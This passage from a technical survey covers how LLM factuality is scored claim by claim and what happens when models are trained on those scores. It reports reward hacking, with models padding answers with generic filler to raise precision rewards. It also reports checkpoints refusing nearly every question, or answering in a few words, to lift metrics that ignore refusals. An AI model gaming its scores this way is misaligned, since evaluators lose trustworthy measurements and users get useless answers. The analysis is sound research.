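F1@K depends on K, which researchers may set to the median number of claims in the answers they compare. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with five values of K, taken from different groups of models. The untrained model's F1@K was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. All six models' scores fell by more than 0.1 between these two values, but the models ranked in the same order at every K. On general instructions, only two models changed places, and the scores of those two never differed by more than 0.004.

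K had more effect on statistical significance. With K at 20, a model trained with FactGRPO had a small but significant lead over the untrained model on biographies, after irrelevant claims were filtered out. Adding one more training run to the group raised the median to 23, and with K at that value the lead was no longer significant.

The order was probably stable because five of the six models wrote answers of similar length, averaging 24 to 30 claims per biography. K matters more when one model writes much shorter answers than another. Suppose model A makes 10 claims, with 9 supported, and model B makes 30, with 21 supported. A has the higher F1@K when K is 11 or less, and B has the higher F1@K when K is 12 or more. At K = 10, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.82, while at K = 30, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.70.

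Answers without any claims create a different problem because their precision, 0 divided by 0, is undefined. The sixth model, which Amatya and colleagues trained with a method called FAITH, usually answers in a few words. On the general instructions, its precision was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as 0, the lowest of the six. Excluding those answers raised it to 0.781, above the next best model's 0.624. The same exclusion might raise the other models' scores, but probably not by much, since their answers averaged at least 25 claims.

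Neither figure describes the FAITH model well. The lower one counts an answer with nothing to check as entirely false. The higher one is based on only about 32 of 248 answers, judging by the ratio of the two scores. F1@K is less sensitive to this choice, since the model would come last with the empty answers (about 0.01) or without them (about 0.09).

Another choice is whether to average the precision of each answer or to pool all the claims. Amatya and colleagues published averages per answer, but their claim counts also allow the pooled figures to be calculated. For the five models that wrote full biographies, the results are:

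| Model | Average per answer (%) | All claims pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 43.5 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 43.2 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 39.8 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 45.1 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 37.9 |

FLAME ranks fourth by one method and first by the other. The methods can disagree because pooling gives longer biographies more influence than averaging per answer does. Only KnowRL's per-answer average differs significantly from the untrained model's, so much of the reordering is among models that the test couldn't distinguish, which a leaderboard showing only ranks would hide.

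### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If 2% of claims are false and an answer has 25 independent claims, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

If 2% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 100 claims has an 87% chance. The share of false claims and the share of answers with an error can therefore rank models differently. A model with 2% false claims and 25 claims per answer makes an error in 40% of its answers, while a model with 3% false claims and 10 claims per answer does so in 26%. The first model is more accurate per claim, but the second is better for a reader who needs an answer with no mistakes, provided its shorter answers say enough.

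The answer-level rate also depends on how false claims are spread across answers. If 2% of claims are false, 25-claim answers contain half a false claim on average. Half of the answers contain a false claim if none has more than one, but only 10% do if each faulty answer has five.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported both kinds of rate for two versions of the model:

| Comparison | Fall in claims with any error | Fall in answers with a major error |
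|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's faster version against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-5's reasoning version against o3 | 65% | 78% |

The newer models did better on both measures, so the choice of measure didn't affect the order. It did affect the size of the improvement. The share of answers with a major error fell by a larger percentage than the share of claims with an error, which is slightly surprising. If errors are independent, and the number of claims per answer and the mix of major and minor errors stay the same, the share of answers with a major error can't fall by the larger percentage. For example, cutting the rate of major errors per claim by 65%, from 2% to 0.7%, would cut the share of 25-claim answers with a major error from 40% to 16%, a fall of 59%.

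The answer-level rate fell by more in both of OpenAI's comparisons, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The newer models may have made fewer claims per answer, made proportionally fewer major errors, or concentrated their errors in fewer answers.

### OpenAI's measures in 2026

For the GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error by one of its earlier models. It removed identifying details, had the new model respond, and measured the share of responses with any factual error and how often the model repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

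OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was greatest when the models had very little time to reason. According to the card, these conversations are especially prone to errors, so error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

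Filler doesn't improve either measure, but the measure of overall errors favours short answers because they have fewer places for an error. A model might do well on the measure of repeated errors by avoiding the subject of the reported error or by making a different mistake. This could partly explain why Sol improved more clearly on repeated errors than on errors overall.

The way the conversations were chosen could also favour newer models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the second would look far better. According to the cards, the conversations came from users of "prior models", but the cards don't specify which. If many came from GPT-5.5, Sol had an advantage over GPT-5.5, and if many came from Sol, Astra had an advantage over Sol. Neither had this advantage if all the conversations came from models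 older than GPT-5.5. In any case, the test contains only errors that users noticed and reported, so it may leave out ones that are hard to spot, such as a wrong medal year in an obscure biography.

OpenAI's announcement of the new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives separate figures for an "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. It lists the benchmark under alignment but doesn't define it. It also describes a test of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, in which Astra made such claims a third as often as Sol. Since 4.2 is about a third of 12.2, the two could be the same test. If so, the figures would not measure errors in claims like those about Lindqvist.

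Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) found from archived copies of the post that OpenAI also changed the figures within hours of publication, to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, and had restored the originals by the next day (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Astra was ahead in every version, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, then back to about three.

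OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. An engineer at another company agreed that late changes to scores are common. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card barely describes the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. With 500 independent items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about ±1.8 points, so a second run could plausibly produce a rate near 2%. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about ±0.6 points, and random variation would not easily explain such a low figure.

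### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard*, a benchmark that combines claim-level and answer-level rates in a single score. They wanted a harder test because the GPT-5 family's error rates on LongFact had fallen to around 1%, even without web search. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims, and a second model asks it two follow-up questions in each conversation.

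For the first three subjects, the pipeline samples five claims from each answer and looks up the cited sources, including full papers. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model wrote. Programming answers rarely cite anything, and a search for a function defined in the answer itself would find nothing, so the judge reads each programming answer whole and marks it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function call. The final score is the unweighted average of the four subjects' scores.

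In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate of the 17 configurations tested, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search was second. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scores show how much the unit matters:

| Subject | What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | Claims | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | Claims | 29.6 | 52.6 |
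| Medical guidelines | Claims | 29.2 | 48.8 |
| Programming | Whole answers | 29.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | | 30.2 | 38.2 |

Claude's lead doesn't depend much on the weights. Programming would have to make up more than 53% of the score, instead of 25%, before GPT-5.2 came first.

However, Claude's lead may depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. A set of answers that people annotated for the project had about 12 claims per answer. If errors were independent, rates of 30% to 50% per claim would mean that nearly every 12-claim answer contained an error, whichever model wrote it. Across all four subjects, the average share of answers with an error would then be about 81% for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.2, which would reverse their order. Real errors cluster, so more of Claude's answers may be error-free than this estimate implies, and Claude might keep its lead. But the claim-level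 rates alone aren't enough to determine which model more often gives an answer without a mistake.

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling the same number of claims from every answer keeps models comparable without a recall term. This stops long answers from dominating the score, but it doesn't correct for padding, because if half of an answer's cited claims are trivial, about half of the sampled ones will be too.

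The effective sample is also smaller than the number of claims, because answers within a conversation are related. The model's earlier answers stay in its context, and it sometimes repeats their mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. Each of the first three subjects has 100 conversations with three answers each, which gives at most 15 claims per conversation and 1,500 per model. If the claims within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, 1,500 claims would be equivalent to about 395 independent ones, and a rate of 30% would have a margin of about ±4.5 points. The difference of 2.6 points on legal cases could then be chance, but the differences of about 20 points on research and medicine could not.

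The same uncertainty might explain why GPT-5.2 without web search had a higher rate on legal cases at medium reasoning effort (33.5%) than at low (28.8%) or high (25.7%). Whether or not the differences are real, the 7.8-point range across settings is larger than the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 on that subject.

The judge may also be more accurate for one model than the other. On research questions with web search, both models cited nonexistent or incorrect sources in about 7% of claims. The cited source failed to support the claim 29.5% of the time for Claude and 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources explains much of this difference, because Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cites more research papers. Many papers are PDFs that the models can't open from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may really have misdescribed them more often.

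But papers are also harder for the judge, which is given only about 1,500 words of retrieved text per claim and could miss a supporting passage in a long document. If this happens often, the judge recognizes a smaller share of supported claims for GPT-5.2 than for Claude, and part of Claude's lead comes from citing sources that are easier to check. People agreed with the judge on 87.9% of their verdicts about whether a source supported a claim, but that test covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, too few to detect such a difference between models.

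## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

Developers use claim scores to train models as well as to compare them. Errors in the score matter more in training, because training makes a model produce more of whatever scored well, including filler and refusals.

Some methods score a collection of answers in advance and train the model to favour the high-scoring ones. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training. A program gives each new answer a number, called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely.

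### Learning from scored examples

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has the model write several answers to each question that calls for facts. A pipeline splits the answers into claims and checks each claim. The answer with the highest share of correct claims becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

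Both answers come from the model itself. In a pilot study with the small model Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues instead used biographies written from retrieved documents as the preferred answers. These biographies were more accurate than the model's own, but training on them lowered its FActScore to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when both answers were its own. Lin and colleagues explain that the retrieved facts were new to the model, so training on them taught it to make claims that weren't based on what it had already learned.

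In the main experiment, with Llama-2 70B, FLAME's biographies scored 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after standard training. Wrong claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, and correct claims rose slightly. On general requests, a judge model chose FLAME's answers over the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers instead of pairs. It counts an answer as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as good only if every claim in it is supported. After training, the F1@100 of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 61.7% to 86.5%.

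Almost all of that gain came from length. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Even at the old precision, an answer with 100 supported claims would score about 87%. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so longer answers weren't necessarily worse. With Llama-3 8B, precision rose more, by 6.6 points.

### Rewards for short answers

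*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason at length before giving a short answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. The reward also includes the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports, plus a point for the right format.

If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points for correctness. Refusing scores 1, so it scores higher on average whenever p is below two thirds. In the closed-book test that Anthropic uses, the threshold is one half.

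On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this training cut a DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. The model improved only by refusing more often, which is reasonable for a model that can answer so few of the questions correctly.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) first sample six answers to each question. They count the model as knowing the answer if at least one is correct, and as honest if all six mean the same thing. The prompt describes the resulting "knowledge state" in words, and the reward combines a point for a correct answer with a bonus or penalty for the state.

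In the published formula, that bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a given question, including a refusal, so only the point for correctness separates good answers from bad ones. A model can earn that point by guessing but not by refusing to answer.

### Why FactGRPO's reward favours extra claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

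R = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main published model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no explicit reward for detail.

The S / (1 + T) term still favours longer answers. If precision stays at P, then S is P × T, and

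S / (1 + T) = P × T / (T + 1)

which rises towards P as T grows. At 80% precision, the term is 0.67 for 5 claims, 0.77 for 25 and 0.78 for 50. The effect is therefore noticeable for short answers and tiny for long ones.

Filler has a larger effect because it raises precision. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected value of the precision term whenever p is above the term's current value. The Lindqvist answer has 6 supported claims out of 7, so the term is 6/8, or 0.75. Almost any general statement about chemists would have a higher probability of being supported than that. Adding six supported statements would raise the term to 12/14, or 0.86, which more than makes up for losing the 0.1 for relevance.

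Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They also trained models with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

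| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Of these four models, the one with the highest precision and the most supported claims had the lowest win rate. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers, they found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated both scores. Adding the relevance term instead of the detail term lowered precision somewhat but raised the win rate above 50%. When they combined all three terms and raised λ to 0.1, supported claims rose to 44.2 per answer, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

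### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of all five methods. They rebuilt each one as closely as they could in its original setup, using released code, data and trained models (checkpoints) where these existed. None of the published results reproduced completely:

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
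| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100, Gemma-2B retrained | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100, Llama-3 8B checkpoint | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, checkpoint | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
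| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| FAITH | Gain in precision from reinforcement learning, without retrieval | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FactAlign's released checkpoint performed fairly well. It made about as many claims as its base model, but 19% fewer unsupported ones and 6% more supported ones, so the gain didn't come from length. The failed Gemma-2B run left out the general training data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and their own test without that data also showed no gain.

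Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on four sets of questions. The table shows F1@K after they removed irrelevant claims, with K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions. The SimpleQA column for wrong answers shows what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals.

| Model | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA wrong (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) | Biographies, F1@20 | General instructions, F1@19 |
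|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Amatya and colleagues found only two significant improvements over the untrained model. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on biographies, though this gain depends on the choice of K. FAITH's precision on biographies after the relevance filter was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

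FactGRPO's results on SimpleQA are worse than its accuracy suggests. Per 1,000 questions, the trained model gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones than the untrained model, because it refused far less often. The reward probably didn't cause this. Refusals had already fallen from 81% to 42% of questions before reinforcement learning, after FactGRPO trained the model on example answers.

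The same was true of the other methods with a separate stage of training on examples. That stage produced most of the change in the model's behaviour, and the later training on scores or rewards made no significant difference on any of the four sets.

### How the rewards failed

The clearest failure is the biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, in which the model described garden designers in general. It scored 0.93 on the S / (1 + T) term, the same as an answer with 13 claims, all supported. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained where his names come from and scored 0.75.

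These answers come from a first training run that left out the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the full reward and got similar results. The judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, so the relevance term added about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3. Answers with more filler still earned higher rewards.

It is less clear that training made the model write more filler, since the untrained model padded its biographies too. On general instructions, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13. The reward gives credit for filler, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own comparison of rewards is better evidence that models learn to exploit this.

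FAITH failed in the opposite way. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model's. This shortening also happened before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to reproduce the short reference answers in quiz datasets. Reinforcement learning did not reverse it, because the reward counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or appears within it. The model also almost never refused to answer, even when FAITH's classifier marked a question as unknown to the model.

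Testing FAITH on biographies is somewhat unfair, since Dong and colleagues define their task as answering questions briefly. Amatya and colleagues included FAITH because Dong and colleagues' paper presents it as a general method for improving factuality.

KnowRL's released checkpoint refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but the score rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35) because the metric ignores refusals. In the KnowRL paper, Ren, Qiao and colleagues report a much smaller rise in refusals, so the released checkpoint may differ from the model they describe.

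When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves, the outcome depended on the settings. Four of five runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. Those four either skipped the initial training on examples or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the KnowRL paper. The fifth run followed the paper on both points, and its model refused about 0.2% of the time.

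### What the reproduction leaves open

Amatya and colleagues ran each training method once for the common comparison, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. They also trained small add-on components, called adapters, instead of updating the whole model.

FactGRPO was at the largest disadvantage because it was trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700. Before testing it, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The result shows that about a tenth of the training isn't enough, but it is little evidence of what the full amount would do.

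FLAME and FAITH were missing parts their designers consider important. On the common model, FLAME's example answers came from people and from Llama-2 70B, not from the model being trained. According to Lin and colleagues' pilot study, training on facts from elsewhere makes a model less accurate. FAITH ran without its last step, in which another model corrects the answer using retrieved passages. The published gain averages about 10 points with that step and 1.2 without it.

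### Evidence that training can work

The original studies have weaknesses too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the evaluation, although with different underlying models. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks, and they did not have people check the answers.

Other researchers have since trained models with rewards based on VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used one as a comparison for their own method, as did Liu and Wang and *Only Say What You Know*. The table shows the effect on biographies:

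| Study | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Precision | 25.9 | 47.1 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Precision | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| Liu and Wang | Precision | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Llama-3.1-8B | F1@K | 48.2 | 55.0 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B | F1@K | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| Amatya and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth of the steps | Precision | 35.8 | 36.9 |

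The rows aren't strictly comparable because the rewards, training data and evaluation pipelines differ, but none of the six shows a loss. The gains range from almost nothing to more than 24 points. Training on claim scores can raise them, but the size of the gain depends heavily on details you can't tell from a method's name.

In experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the VeriScore reward cut the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but it also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 54.7% to 42.2%. AlpacaEval gives a model general requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers. The trained model tended to write vaguer, more obviously true statements.

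Their alternative is a binary reward that scores the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims. A model compares the answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Filler can't offset an error, since one contradiction makes the reward 0. With this reward, the share of wrong claims fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 53.9%.

The binary reward favours short answers, as does any measure that counts answers containing an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues got short, uninformative answers when they weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward also doesn't penalise claims that no document contradicts, so an invented childhood illness for Lindqvist would probably not lower it.

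*Only Say What You Know* trains the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and base its answer on the reliable ones. The labels come from VeriScore, and GPT-5 rewrites the example answers to leave out or tone down unreliable content. Across five benchmarks, average F1@K rose from 61.5% to 71.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6% to 70.6% for Qwen3-8B. In the same tests, the binary reward raised Llama's score to 68.1% but Qwen3-8B's only to 65.8%. VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to its verdicts.

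Liu and Wang's results suggest that training a model to match its confidence to its accuracy can improve precision more than rewarding correct claims. On biographies, precision was 49.2% before this training, 64.7% after it, and 65.9% after the final stage, which introduced the reward for correct claims. That reward gives each correct claim 0.4 points and subtracts 0.6 for each wrong one, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. Filler would still earn points, so an answer that fails a relevance check gets −1.

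### Three wrong decisions

A developer who saves several checkpoints during training has to choose one to keep. Claim scores could lead to at least three bad choices.

**Keeping a checkpoint that pads its answers.** Suppose the developer had to choose between three of the versions of FactGRPO that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared: one trained for precision alone, one for precision and detail, and one for precision and relevance. The version trained for precision and detail would win on both precision and the number of supported claims, and so probably on F1@K too, but it is also the one whose answers the judge ranked lowest. The mistake would be hard to notice from the scores alone, because more supported claims normally suggest that the model hasn't gained precision by saying less.

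Developers who choose checkpoints by these scores may reject one that answers hard questions. Suppose two checkpoints are asked to write biographies of 60 famous and 40 obscure people. Both reach 90% precision on the famous ones. Checkpoint A refuses the obscure ones, and checkpoint B answers them with 60% precision. If the average leaves out refusals, as FActScore's does, A scores 90% and B scores 78%. The developer would reject B even though it does equally well on the famous people and gives some information about the others. B could be the better choice if it marks its doubtful claims as uncertain, but the score doesn't account for such warnings.

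F1@K can lead to the opposite mistake because it scores refusals as 0. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Llama-3.1-8B to abstain when unsure lowered its average F1@K from 61.5% to 24.2%. The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether the model refused sensibly or far too often.

Missing evidence makes the problem worse for obscure subjects, because a checkpoint that states true but poorly documented facts can score lower than one that leaves them out. If the same verifier provides the reward, training will also discourage the model from mentioning those facts.

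**A model can score as more honest just by saying less.** Precision often rises when a model makes fewer claims, and some researchers describe precision as honesty. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a claim-based reward that needs no live search, defines "factual honesty" as the share of an answer's claims that are true. By that definition, FAITH's three-word biographies, with 37.4% precision, were more honest than the untrained model's, with 35.1%.

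Counting the correct claims that remain helps to show whether a model is dropping false claims or just writing less. With the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, about 4 correct ones would have remained. It therefore removed mostly false claims, which suggests that it could distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent.

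KnowRL's released checkpoint provides no such evidence. The original model answered 449 SimpleQA questions and got nine right. The checkpoint answered 35 and got two right. If it had picked 35 of the original model's 449 questions at random and answered them equally well, it would have got 0.7 right on average, so getting two right could easily be chance. The checkpoint gave 33 wrong answers instead of 440, which users may well prefer, but a model that refused almost everything regardless of what it knew could have done about as well.

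## Which changes make the measurement more reliable?

Researchers have proposed many changes to claim pipelines, and their tests measure different things. A change can bring scores closer to human judgment, make repeated runs agree, or only raise the scores. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports a gain of the last kind. Tran and colleagues compared extracted claims with reference lists, first by shared words and then by similarity of meaning. The second measure gave scores 15 to 32 points higher for the same extracted claims. It may well be the better measure, because it gives credit for paraphrases, but the extractor hadn't improved.

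### Better extraction

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that works through an answer sentence by sentence. A language model first removes anything unverifiable, then looks for ambiguity. For example, "Lindqvist studied zeolites and clays in Uppsala and Lund" could mean that she studied both materials in both cities, or one in each. If the surrounding text settles the meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make it clear. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence. It then splits what remains into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets.

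Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. DnD, the prompt from Wanner and colleagues, splits sentences and adds context in one step.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text (%) | Coverage (%) | Claims that pass the context test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 62.5 | 78.3 |
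| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 57.3 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 56.2 | 78.4 |

In the coverage test, GPT-4o divided each sentence into pieces of information and marked which ones were verifiable. A good extractor includes the verifiable pieces and leaves out the rest. Claimify included 88% of the verifiable pieces and VeriScore only 56%, so VeriScore's scores may leave out many of an answer's verifiable claims.

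The context test adds as much context as possible to a claim, then searches for evidence for both the original and expanded versions. A claim fails if the added context changes the verdict, or if the evidence found for the original supports only that version. For instance, a page about a different Mara Lindqvist might support "Mara Lindqvist was a chemist" but not the expanded claim. Claimify's lead is small on this test, and it almost disappears if only changed verdicts count as failures, at 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% of VeriScore's.

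Most of these judgments came from GPT-4o, although Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples and usually agreed with it. But human annotators labeled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Claimify matched those labels 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.0% for VeriScore. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements. By Krippendorff's standards, 0.72 supports only tentative conclusions, and the discussions may have inflated it.

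Claimify doesn't settle how finely to split a text, which Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately left out of their tests because splitting has no clear endpoint. For example, a claim that California banned plastic bags could yield the claim that California exists. DnD produced 3.7 times as many claims as VeriScore, and the tests don't show which count to use as the denominator. Dropping ambiguous sentences could also favour a vague model, though Claimify dropped only 3.2% of sentences when it ran on GPT-4o.

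In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) offers a way to penalise repetition as well as coarse splitting. A small model puts two claims in the same group if either entails the other. The score is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. With natural logarithms, the two-sentence split of the Lindqvist answer scores 0.69 and the seven-claim split scores 1.95. The eleven-claim split scores only about 1.37, because its four trivial claims join the groups about her birth and her medal. The measure therefore favours the seven-claim list, whereas counting supported claims favours the longest.

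Huang also scored completeness (whether the claims together cover the text) and correctness (whether the text supports each claim), and trained an extractor with the sum of these and the entropy score as its reward. Training raised the entropy score from 0.253 to 0.282 and hardly changed the other two. In fact-checking, the extractor's claims led to lower balanced accuracy than either GPT-4's claims or the undivided text with all seven verifiers tested. The best verifier reached 74.7% on undivided texts and 72.4% with the extractor's claims. Huang attributes this to the rule that a text passes only if every claim passes, and factual precision doesn't use that rule. Even so, the extractor improved only on the metrics used as its reward.

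In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) use the verifier's verdicts to help train the claim extractor, a model with 8 billion parameters. The extractor first learns from a much larger model's examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct formatting, for claims that meet a quality checklist, and for claims that lead the verifier to the same verdict that humans gave the original text.

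The trained extractor agreed with people better than two prompted extractors did on whether a whole sentence or answer was supported. Across six test settings, it reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's, all with the same base model. It also produced 8.1 claims per text, compared with FActScore's 22.9. However, an extractor can get the overall judgment right and still give the wrong share of supported claims.

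When Magomere and colleagues dropped the checklist and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's accuracy, the extractor split texts less. Compared with the untrained model, macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in training, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of answers to general questions. Full training, which included the checklist, brought the FELM score to 67.2%, still below the untrained model. With a verifier it hadn't been trained for, the trained extractor had an average macro-F1 of 60.4%, against 56.0% for the untrained model. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping the same verifier, although it did worse than the untrained model on the longest answers.

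### Other units

FaStfact, the pipeline from Wan and colleagues, can process a whole answer at once. In a single step, a model lists the claims and judges each one from memory. If the model gives a verdict a high enough probability, the pipeline skips the web search for that claim. For the remaining claims, it retrieves full web pages instead of snippets. FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

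Wan and colleagues compared the scores with human annotations of 400 answers. The average human score was 0.792. FaStfact's was 0.780, VeriScore's 0.899 and SAFE's 0.960. FaStfact's average was the closest, but its errors partly cancelled out in that average. It scored biographies 0.155 too high and answers from HelloBench, a set of open-ended requests, 0.115 too low. The size of the gap averaged about 0.07 across the five sources of questions.

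The human standard is also biased towards FaStfact, because the annotators created it by correcting FaStfact's lists and left about 87% of the claims unchanged. An extractor that split the text differently, but just as sensibly, would have scored lower. Annotators who edited the same answers agreed 93.6% of the time on whether to keep, revise or remove a claim. If they used those three options at the average rates, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.72.

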